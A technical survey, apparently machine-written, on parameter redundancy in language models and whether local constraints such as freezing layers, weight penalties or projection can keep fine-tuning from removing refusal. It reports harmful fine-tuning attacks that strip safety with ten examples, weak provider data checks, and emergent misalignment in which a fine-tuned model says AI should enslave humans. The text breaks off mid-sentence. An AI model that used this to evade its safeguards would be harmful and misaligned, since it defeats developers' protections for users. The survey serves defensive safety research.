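# Parameter redundancy in language models and whether fine-tuning can get round local safety constraints

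## How fine-tuning removes safe behaviour, and what a local constraint is

Parameter redundancy means that many different settings or subsets of a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can produce the same behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are highly redundant because they have billions of weights, far more than any one behaviour needs. This matters for AI safety because developers want a model's good behaviour to survive when someone trains the model further, and many of their methods restrict only part of what that training may change. If the unrestricted part can produce the same harmful answers, the restriction may achieve little. Researchers disagree about how far this happens in practice.

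### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and most of them are in large matrices. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which an embedding turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers transforms that vector, and an unembedding turns the result into scores for the next token.

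The vector that runs up through the stack is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, and the stream does no processing of its own. The update at layer l, in the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), is

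hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where h is the stream vector for one token, a is what the attention heads add and f is what the MLP adds. Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer, carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Its neurons are small units that each take a weighted sum of the stream and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

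A pathway is a chain of these components through which an input affects an output. Because the components add their outputs to the residual stream, a model can contain a great many pathways. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Different combinations of contributions can add up to the same vector. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, changes the weights but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same.

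After the last layer, the stream vector at the last token is the final hidden state, h. Each token t in the vocabulary has a vector wₜ in the unembedding matrix, and the token's score is the dot product h · wₜ. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The lower layers can affect the choice of the next token only through h.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the training text, the gradient gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to raise the loss, and the training program moves all the weights a small step the other way. Then it repeats. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and afterwards fine-tune it, which means continuing the same process on a much smaller and more specific dataset. For prompts x and wanted answers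 y, fine-tuning lowers

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their values at the start. The formula contains no term for anything the model could already do. Older behaviour survives only so far as the new data happen not to disturb it.

In full fine-tuning every weight may move, which is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, that keeps each original matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

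W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, BA can be added to W₀ to give a single matrix of the original size. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

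(LoRA already freezes the original weights, in a literal sense, and still changes what the model does, because the model computes with the sum W₀ + BA. A defence that freezes a layer therefore has to keep adapters off that layer as well.)

### How refusal gets in and how it comes out

After pretraining, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to decline requests. Refusal, which means declining a harmful request, comes from later training. One method is instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model. *From Parameter Dynamics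 to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists RLHF and DPO as the typical methods before release. All three methods change the model's weights, and further training can change them again.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that very little fine-tuning can remove safe behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that got a 5. The rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2 after only five gradient steps. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no harmful content, written to instil obedience, had a similar effect. Ordinary data had a smaller one. After training on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions,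 the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Mixing examples of refusal into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data lowered the rate, but not to its original level. "Harmful fine-tuning" here covers both deliberate and accidental cases.

Later work has confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen3, Gemma-3, Ministral and OLMo-2 families. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the data. LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven main models, while maths problems and medical exam questions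 usually had little effect (the exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose refusal fell by 23 to 35 points after training on maths problems). Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B initially complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, but with 34% to 59% after LoRA on instruction-style data and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same datasets. The models were all open and had 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

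Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour, not limited to refusal, that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 50%.

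### Four kinds of local constraint

An obvious response is to limit what fine-tuning can change. A local constraint restricts only some of those changes, so the model can still learn the customer's task. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences by whether they limit the distance the weights move, the direction of the update, or the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). Freezing chosen weights is a fourth kind.

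Freezing fixes which weights may move:

θᵢ = θ₀ᵢ for every weight i in a chosen set S

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) is the most direct example. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how SPPFT's inventors found a run of middle layers that the model relies on to recognise malicious requests, then blocked the gradients to those layers during fine-tuning.

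A distance penalty lets every weight move but charges for the total movement:

minimise L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lisa uses this kind of penalty. It depends on how far a model is from θ₀, not in which direction, so it is the same for two equally distant models even if one has learnt to summarise contracts and the other to help with fraud.

Projection restricts direction and leaves distance open. It replaces the update ΔW to a matrix by

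ΔW′ = PΔW

where P keeps the permitted directions and deletes the others. Safe LoRA derives P from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the model and applies it once training is over. Other methods filter the gradient at every step, a technique known as gradient masking. (Masking a whole layer's gradient amounts to freezing the layer, so the boundary with the first kind is soft.)

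The last kind concerns what the weights compute. For an input x and an activation h somewhere inside the model, it tries to keep small the drift

‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

Vaccine works towards this goal during safety training, before fine-tuning, by making the model less sensitive to disturbances in its activations. A defender can also add a penalty on the drift to the loss during fine-tuning.

Any of these constraints, if made strict enough, keeps fine-tuning from making the model less safe, because it stops the model from changing at all. But the model then can't learn the customer's task either. Useful constraints fall between this extreme and no constraint, and they always leave a very large space of permitted changes.

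### Who runs the training

A constraint's usefulness depends on who can apply it. In the first of two settings, a provider keeps the weights on its own machines and sells fine-tuning as a service. The user uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model on it and gives the user access to the result. The provider can freeze, penalise or project as it likes. The user controls only the data, but that still gives them considerable influence. In 2023 the data checks on OpenAI's service flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. Many customers of such a service mean no harm, however. Lee and colleagues therefore treat datasets that contain a few bad examples by accident separately from those whose author chose the proportion of harmful examples, because a freeze that works against the first kind can fail against the second.

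In the second setting the user has the weights, as anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama does. A frozen layer or penalty term is part of the provider's training program, not the weights, so the user can fine-tune with a program that leaves it out. A provider's constraint therefore offers little protection here, however well it works on the provider's own machines. Protection would have to be built into the weights before release, which is a separate line of research. TAR, for instance, is designed to produce safeguards that last through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Most of the argument over local constraints concerns the provider's setting, although experimenters commonly test such constraints on open models, where they can control the training run.

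### What the safety numbers measure

Refusal rate and harmfulness of output are different quantities, and papers differ in which one they report. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful when the answer lacks the usual refusal phrases. Lu and colleagues use the Harmful Score, the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an automatic classifier labels harmful.

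Measures of refusal and harmfulness can disagree in either direction. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests for both refusal and safety, and the scores disagreed on 9,653 of them, about 11%. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated it safe. A model may lecture the user or offer something harmless instead of what the user wanted. Cao and colleagues label such answers deflection and have a separate label for incoherent text, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. A collapse in refusal can therefore overstate the harm. Refusal rates can also understate it, as with the models trained on insecure code. According to Betley and colleagues, these models typically still refuse explicit harmful requests but give malicious answers to innocent questions, so they would pass a test that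 measured only refusal.

A high refusal rate can also be misleading. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried brought refusal of harmful requests back to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless ones. All these figures also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tune with a different random seed, harmful compliance typically shifted by about 5 points, and in one case by 26, so small differences between defences tested only once may be due to chance.

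### The question

Researchers disagree about whether constraining part of a model can stop fine-tuning from producing unsafe behaviour through the rest. Lu and colleagues argue that it cannot, because a model with so many spare parameters always has another route to the same harmful output. A second view is that safe behaviour depends on few parameters (Wei and colleagues estimate about 3% of the weights in Llama-2's chat models), so a defender can find and protect those and leave the others free to change. A third view accepts the redundancy but holds that a constraint works if it is placed where every pathway must pass. The leading candidate for that place is the final hidden state.

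## Measuring redundancy in the weights

Researchers use the word redundancy for four different properties, and a model can have plenty of one and little of another. A weight is removable if the model works as well without it. A weight has backup if other weights can take over its role. A weight that does nothing is removable without any backup. Equivalence means that many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Reachability is high if training can produce a new behaviour by changing only a few weights, or by moving all of them in only a few directions.

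The argument against local constraints depends on reachability, which is whether training on harmful examples can get from the original weights θ₀ to harmful answers by changing only what the constraint leaves free. The other three properties are only indirect evidence. If a weight is removable, the old behaviour didn't need it, but training that weight may still not produce a new behaviour. Backup describes how existing behaviour survives damage. Equivalence guarantees that other settings with the same behaviour exist, but a constrained training run may be unable to reach them.

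### Removing single weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero and measures the damage. The simplest method zeroes the smallest ones. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, tried this on OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights. Accuracy held until 10% of the weights were gone and collapsed beyond 30%. Their own method removes 50% to 60% with little loss and no retraining, largely because it adjusts the weights that remain. For a layer with weights W and a sample of typical inputs X, it looks for a mask M of zeros and ones, and new weights Ŵ, that minimise

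‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The layer's outputs then stay as close as possible to what they were. Suppose two inputs to a layer are nearly always equal. The method can delete the weight on one and add its value to the weight on the other. In general, deleting weight wₘ costs

wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

where H = XXᵀ records how the inputs vary together. The denominator is large when the other inputs almost determine input m, so even a large weight can be cheap to delete.

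Part of the gap between the two methods therefore measures backup, meaning that many of the deleted weights were useful but neighbouring weights could replace them. Part of the gap also comes from a better choice of which weights to delete. At the same share of weights removed, the larger OPT models lost less accuracy than the smaller ones.

Deleting whole units gives much lower figures. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, classed 14.8% of Llama-2-7B-Chat as redundant and 6.6% of the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing those units lowered average accuracy by 2.8 and 0.4 points respectively.

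### Removing layers

If someone deletes a layer, the next one receives the residual stream as it was before the deleted layer. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the angle between the stream vector entering a block of n layers and the vector leaving it. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, because it changed the stream's direction least, and then "healed" the model with a little LoRA training on ordinary web text. As they removed more layers, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came once they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell with any amount of pruning.

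Newer models seem to have fewer redundant layers. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used seven search methods to choose which 7 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers to remove, without healing (fine-tuning to recover lost performance). With the best method, average accuracy on six question-answering tests fell from 75.9% to 62.5%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 61.0%.

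Kim and colleagues also found that the best layers to remove depended on what they were trying to preserve. They removed mostly consecutive middle and late layers when preserving next-token prediction, but scattered layers when preserving performance on commonsense questions. The second choice raised Llama-3.1-8B's average perplexity on ordinary text (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens) from 10 to 166, compared with 21 when they used the same simple search to preserve prediction. So a layer can be redundant for one task but essential for another, and one that seems redundant on commonsense questions may matter a great deal for refusal.

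The most thorough measurements of layers in combination come from Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, who tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models. They removed layers in groups of two. Each model had between three and five groups, usually the first ones, whose individual removal more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, removing two nearby groups did more damage than the combined damage of removing each alone, as one would expect if nearby layers compensate for each other. Su and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance with a simple repair, fitting one matrix to imitate each run of missing layers and merging it into the layer before. With 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers removed, the best possible choice of layers gave a perplexity of 84 without the repair and 35 with it, against 14 for the full model.

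*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) suggests why later layers are easier to remove. Nearly all layers matter for the current token, but the computations in the second half of the model depend very little on one another. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5 models also underuse their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks.

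Healing is the pruning evidence most relevant to the safety question, because it tests whether training the remaining weights can restore a behaviour. How much returns depends on the behaviour. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained what was left on answers the full model had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. Full fine-tuning on GSM8K's own training problems raised its score on that benchmark from 0.9% to only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral-7B recovered to 11.3%, from an original 46.1%. The models had lost some basic arithmetic, including sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6.

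A modest amount of training on the rest of a model therefore can't rebuild every lost ability. Choosing to comply with a request is probably much simpler than arithmetic, but pruning experiments on maths can't confirm this guess. Those experiments also remove parts of the model, whereas a frozen layer keeps working.

### Different weights, same function

A network with two neurons and one input shows how equivalence works:

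y = a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Let w₁ = 2, a₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and a₂ = 4. For positive x the output is 6x + 4x = 10x, and for negative x it is zero. Tripling w₁ to 6 and dividing a₁ by three, to 1, leaves the output the same for every x, because max(0, 3z) = 3 · max(0, z). A change of weights that leaves the function unchanged, like this one, is called a symmetry. Swapping the two neurons is also a symmetry. In a large network every such neuron can be rescaled separately, so infinitely many weight settings give the same function.

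The first neuron can also produce the whole output by itself. With w₁ back at 2, setting a₁ = 5 and a₂ = 0 still gives 10x. This makes the second neuron removable, which it wasn't before, even though the function hasn't changed. Whether a weight is removable can therefore depend on which of many equivalent settings training reached.

Freezing is where reachability comes in. Return to the original weights and freeze the first neuron, which contributes 6x. If someone wants the network to output x instead of 10x, training only has to move a₂ from 4 to −5. Neither neuron was removable at the start, and the freeze fails anyway. (A real model has many behaviours to keep at once, so the free part may have much less room than this.)

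To count the freedom near a given setting, researchers use curvature. Near a minimum of the loss, a small change δ to the weights gives

L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. A large eigenvalue marks a stiff direction, in which a small step raises the loss sharply, and an eigenvalue near zero marks a flat one. If the only training example for the two-neuron network is x = 1, y = 10, the squared error is (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ − 10)². Its Hessian has eigenvalues 60, 0, 0 and 0: four weights, but only one direction that the data pin down. According to Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, studies of deep networks commonly find the same pattern, a few large eigenvalues and a great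 mass of them near zero.

Curvature is a flawed measure of redundancy because it can change when the function doesn't. Tripling w₁ and dividing a₁ by three leaves the function the same but raises the large eigenvalue from 60 to 108. The number of exactly flat directions is still three, so in this example the count is more reliable than the size of the eigenvalue.

A bigger problem for safety is that the Hessian on ordinary text doesn't distinguish directions that are flat on every input from those that are flat on ordinary text but steep on harmful requests. Directions of the first kind, such as symmetries, are no use to an attacker because moving along them changes nothing. The second kind is dangerous because moving along them changes only the answers to harmful requests.

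### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension measures reachability much more directly. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to pretrained language models, using a method that Chunyuan Li and colleagues had introduced in 2018. Instead of training all D weights, they wrote

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where z is a list of d numbers, with d far smaller than D, and P is a D-by-d matrix drawn at random and never changed. Training adjusts only z. It starts at zero, so the first model in the run is the pretrained one, and every later model lies in a random d-dimensional slice through θ₀.

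The experimenter first fine-tunes all the weights and sets a target of 90% of the resulting accuracy, so if full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%. The experimenter then draws P, trains z and checks the accuracy for different values of d. The smallest d that reaches the target is called d₉₀. Storing a full random P for RoBERTa-Large at d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing the whole matrix. In one version they also trained a scale factor for each layer, counted as part of d, so that training could make larger changes in the layers where they were useful.

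Their two main tasks were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which asks the same of two questions and has 363,000. With the layer scaling, Aghajanyan and colleagues estimated:

| Model | d₉₀ on MRPC | d₉₀ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

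RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so for MRPC it needed fewer than one trainable number per million weights. The larger model of each pair needed fewer numbers than the smaller one, and the same trend appeared across a wider collection that included T5, BART and XLNet. Those models also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A cleaner experiment measured a single RoBERTa-Base model every 10,000 steps of pretraining, on up to six tasks. d₉₀ kept falling during pretraining, and harder tasks had higher values throughout.

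Geometry explains how so few numbers can be enough. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly cross a given plane but miss another given line. A solution set that is flat in most directions is like the plane, so a slice needs only about as many dimensions as the set has constraints to meet it. Larsen and colleagues gave a similar account for neural networks. Cheng and colleagues build on it and show that, for a simple bowl-shaped loss, the required d also depends on where the solution lies. Two problems with identical curvature can need different numbers of dimensions if the solution lies along the stiff directions in one and the flat directions in the other.

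d₉₀ has limits that matter here. The bar is low: on a yes-or-no task a coin flip already scores 50%, so reaching 76.5% instead of 85% means achieving about three-quarters of the possible improvement. On the other hand, a random slice is a crude way to search, so the true minimum is probably smaller than the estimate. The most important limit for safety is that Pz moves every weight in the model. A small d₉₀ shows that training needs few directions when it may draw on the whole network. It doesn't show that training can manage with a particular set of layers frozen.

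(Small dimensions also help in proofs about generalisation. For m training examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues bound the gap between training error and error on new examples by a term of order √(d/m), however many weights the model has. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses very small updates to derive bounds for reinforcement learning. The 2020 bound can't explain why ten harmful examples are enough to weaken refusal, since √(200/10) is above 4 and an error rate never exceeds 1.)

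### Very small updates in current models

The smallest numbers so far come from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA to a method they call TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest directions of the original matrix W. The small matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers vᵢ. Many matrices can share the same v, which greatly reduces how many numbers need training. With 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K.

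It is less clear how much of that is improvement, because Morris and colleagues give the starting score as 76% in their text and 88.2% in their table of results. Their harder benchmarks are more informative. Averaged over six maths tests, the same model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trainable numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full training. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. As in the 2020 results, larger models needed fewer trainable numbers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

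Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written answers, did much worse at this size, scoring 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written answer makes the model learn many irrelevant details, while a reward carries only about one bit of information per attempt. Harmful fine-tuning usually uses supervised training on examples, so the figure of 13 shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

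Supervised training can still work with few trained parameters if the update has a suitable form. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector per layer and added it to the residual stream, using the same vectors for every input. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this requires about 40,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA at rank 8. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the models without fine-tuning.

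Gröger and colleagues also took trained LoRA updates apart. What LoRA adds to a layer's computation can be split into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. On the 17 tasks, the average alone kept 85% of the improvement. The remainder alone kept between 61% and 84%, depending on how they removed the average. Two separate parts of one update could each do most of the work, which is the kind of result that should worry anyone planning to block just one of them. (They made the split after training, so it doesn't show what training would have done with one part blocked from the start.)

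The constant part kept less of the gain (74%) on arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, that the model could learn only from the new data. Small updates seem to work best when they bring out something the model can already do, and harmful compliance may well be an example. As Li and Kim point out, a model that can fulfil a malicious request must already have the knowledge it needs, so only its tendency to comply has to change.

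The kind of subset matters as well as its size. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that training a sparse set of individual weights does worse than a low-rank update. The useful directions for fine-tuning rarely line up with individual weights, so a few scattered weights capture almost none of them. This offers some protection if a defender can freeze nearly all the weights, but most defenders freeze only a small part.

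One recent result looked like even stronger evidence of reachability. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and checked whether it got better at a task. They define solution density as the probability that noise ε raises the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this probability rose steadily with size. Selecting the best 50 of 5,000 copies with noise added to their weights, then combining their answers by vote, matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most cases. Gan and Isola concluded that many task experts lie close to a large model's weights.

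Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without adding noise to the weights. They froze the model and added a fixed random bias to its output scores, then selected and voted as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with noise in every weight. Most of the gain seems to come from trying varied answers and voting on them. Experts may still exist near the pretrained weights, but the voting results are poor evidence for them.

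### Whether longer pretraining uses up the spare weights

Developers now pretrain models of a given size on far more text than they did in 2020, so old measurements of redundancy may be out of date. Gromov and colleagues guessed that smaller models tolerate less pruning partly because longer training had made their weights less redundant. Later work supports this idea. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantisation, which stores each trained weight with fewer digits, does more harm to models trained on more text and, for a fixed amount of text, less harm to larger models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that a weight change of a given size causes more forgetting after longer pretraining.

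These findings concern a different property from d₉₀, which Aghajanyan and colleagues saw fall during pretraining, so the results don't necessarily conflict. More training seems to leave a model with fewer weights that can be removed without harm, while letting it learn new tasks with fewer trainable parameters. If both trends hold in the same models, a model that is hard to prune isn't necessarily hard to retrain, and pruning figures are a poor guide to whether a freeze will hold. But the evidence for each trend comes from different models, and the d₉₀ measurements stop at 200,000 training steps of a small model from 2020.

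Distance penalties, which discourage large changes to the weights during fine-tuning, may also be less effective in more sensitive models. If the same change to the weights erases more of what a heavily trained model has learnt, a penalty that protected refusal in an older model could be too weak for a newer one.

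## Measuring redundancy in the computation: self-repair and alternative circuits

Researchers can also look for redundancy without changing any weights. They disable one component while the model processes a prompt and check whether the answer stays the same. If it does, either the component didn't matter or something else compensated for its loss.

### Ablation

Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. The experimenter replaces the component's output with another value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. In zero ablation, the replacement is a vector of zeros. In mean ablation, it is the component's average output over many inputs. In resample ablation, it is the component's output on a different prompt, so this is a form of activation patching (replacing an internal state of one run with that of another).

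The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they took on other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations barely varied between questions and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city, so they seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs. Setting them to zero therefore put the model in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce.

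### Direct and total effects

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a token's score is a sum of one contribution per component, apart from a rescaling step at the end. A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum. Its total effect is how much the score changes when an experimenter ablates it and every later component responds to the change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

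self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect effect

Suppose component A adds 3 units to the correct token's score, a later component B adds nothing, and the rest of the model adds 5, for a total of 8. If an experimenter removes A and holds B at its old output, the score falls to 5, so A's direct effect is 3. If B is free to respond and adds 2, the score falls only to 7, so A's total effect is 1. Self-repair is the difference between the direct and total effects, 3 − 1 = 2.

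A model with no backup can produce the same measurements. Suppose B normally subtracts 2 because it damps whatever A writes, while the rest of the model adds 7. When A is removed, B has nothing to damp, so it stops subtracting 2 even though it hasn't taken over A's work.

| Run | A | B | Rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup, model intact | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B is a backup, A removed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
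| B is a brake, model intact | 3 | −2 | 7 | 8 |
| B is a brake, A removed | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Removing A causes a drop of 1 unit in both models, but B is a second source of the right answer only in the model where it acts as a backup. Much of the dispute about self-repair is over which of the two cases occurs in real models.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair in 2022, in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A few heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated those heads, others in later layers that had been doing very little began to copy the name instead. They suspected that the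 cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so could train a model to work with components missing.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more.

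At the middle layers, the downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost score. This figure overstates how well the model can produce the fact by another route, because it combines extra work by attention layers with a change in the late MLP layers. Those MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's leading token, and they lower it less when an ablation has already weakened it. Their share of the response grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, where the response was most predictable, they accounted for almost all of it.

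Rushing and Nanda checked whether self-repair also happens outside tasks chosen for study. They ablated single attention heads in several model families, usually on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, the model might make up for nearly all of the lost effect on one token and none of it on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

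Part of the cause is simple arithmetic. Before computing scores, a transformer divides the final stream vector by a factor S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 15, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half of the expected loss of 0.5, even though the outputs of the other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. In Pythia-160M, zeroing one head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's score even where the head had been adding to it.

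They traced another part of self-repair to a small number of neurons, many of which normally counteract the head's output. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth or more of what one ablated head had contributed. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

The backup name movers are better evidence of a spare route to the answer than rescaling or reduced suppression, neither of which is one. Rushing and Nanda saw these heads copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. The heads also started copying names in the IOI task when they were given the residual stream from the earlier point where the name movers read it. One explanation is that several heads can do the job, the earliest one does it, and its output keeps the others from repeating it. This can't be true of every head, though. Rushing and Nanda's impression was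 that some basic heads, such as those that look back at the previous token, have no backup.

### How much of the repair comes from the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair looks like a reaction to damage mainly because ablation is imprecise. A replacement value can partly remove, fully remove or reverse a component's signal, and experimenters rarely know which.

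Their measure uses pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. The model has to answer "True" or "False". Say a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint (a + a′)/2 and Δ the difference a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then delivers the dose

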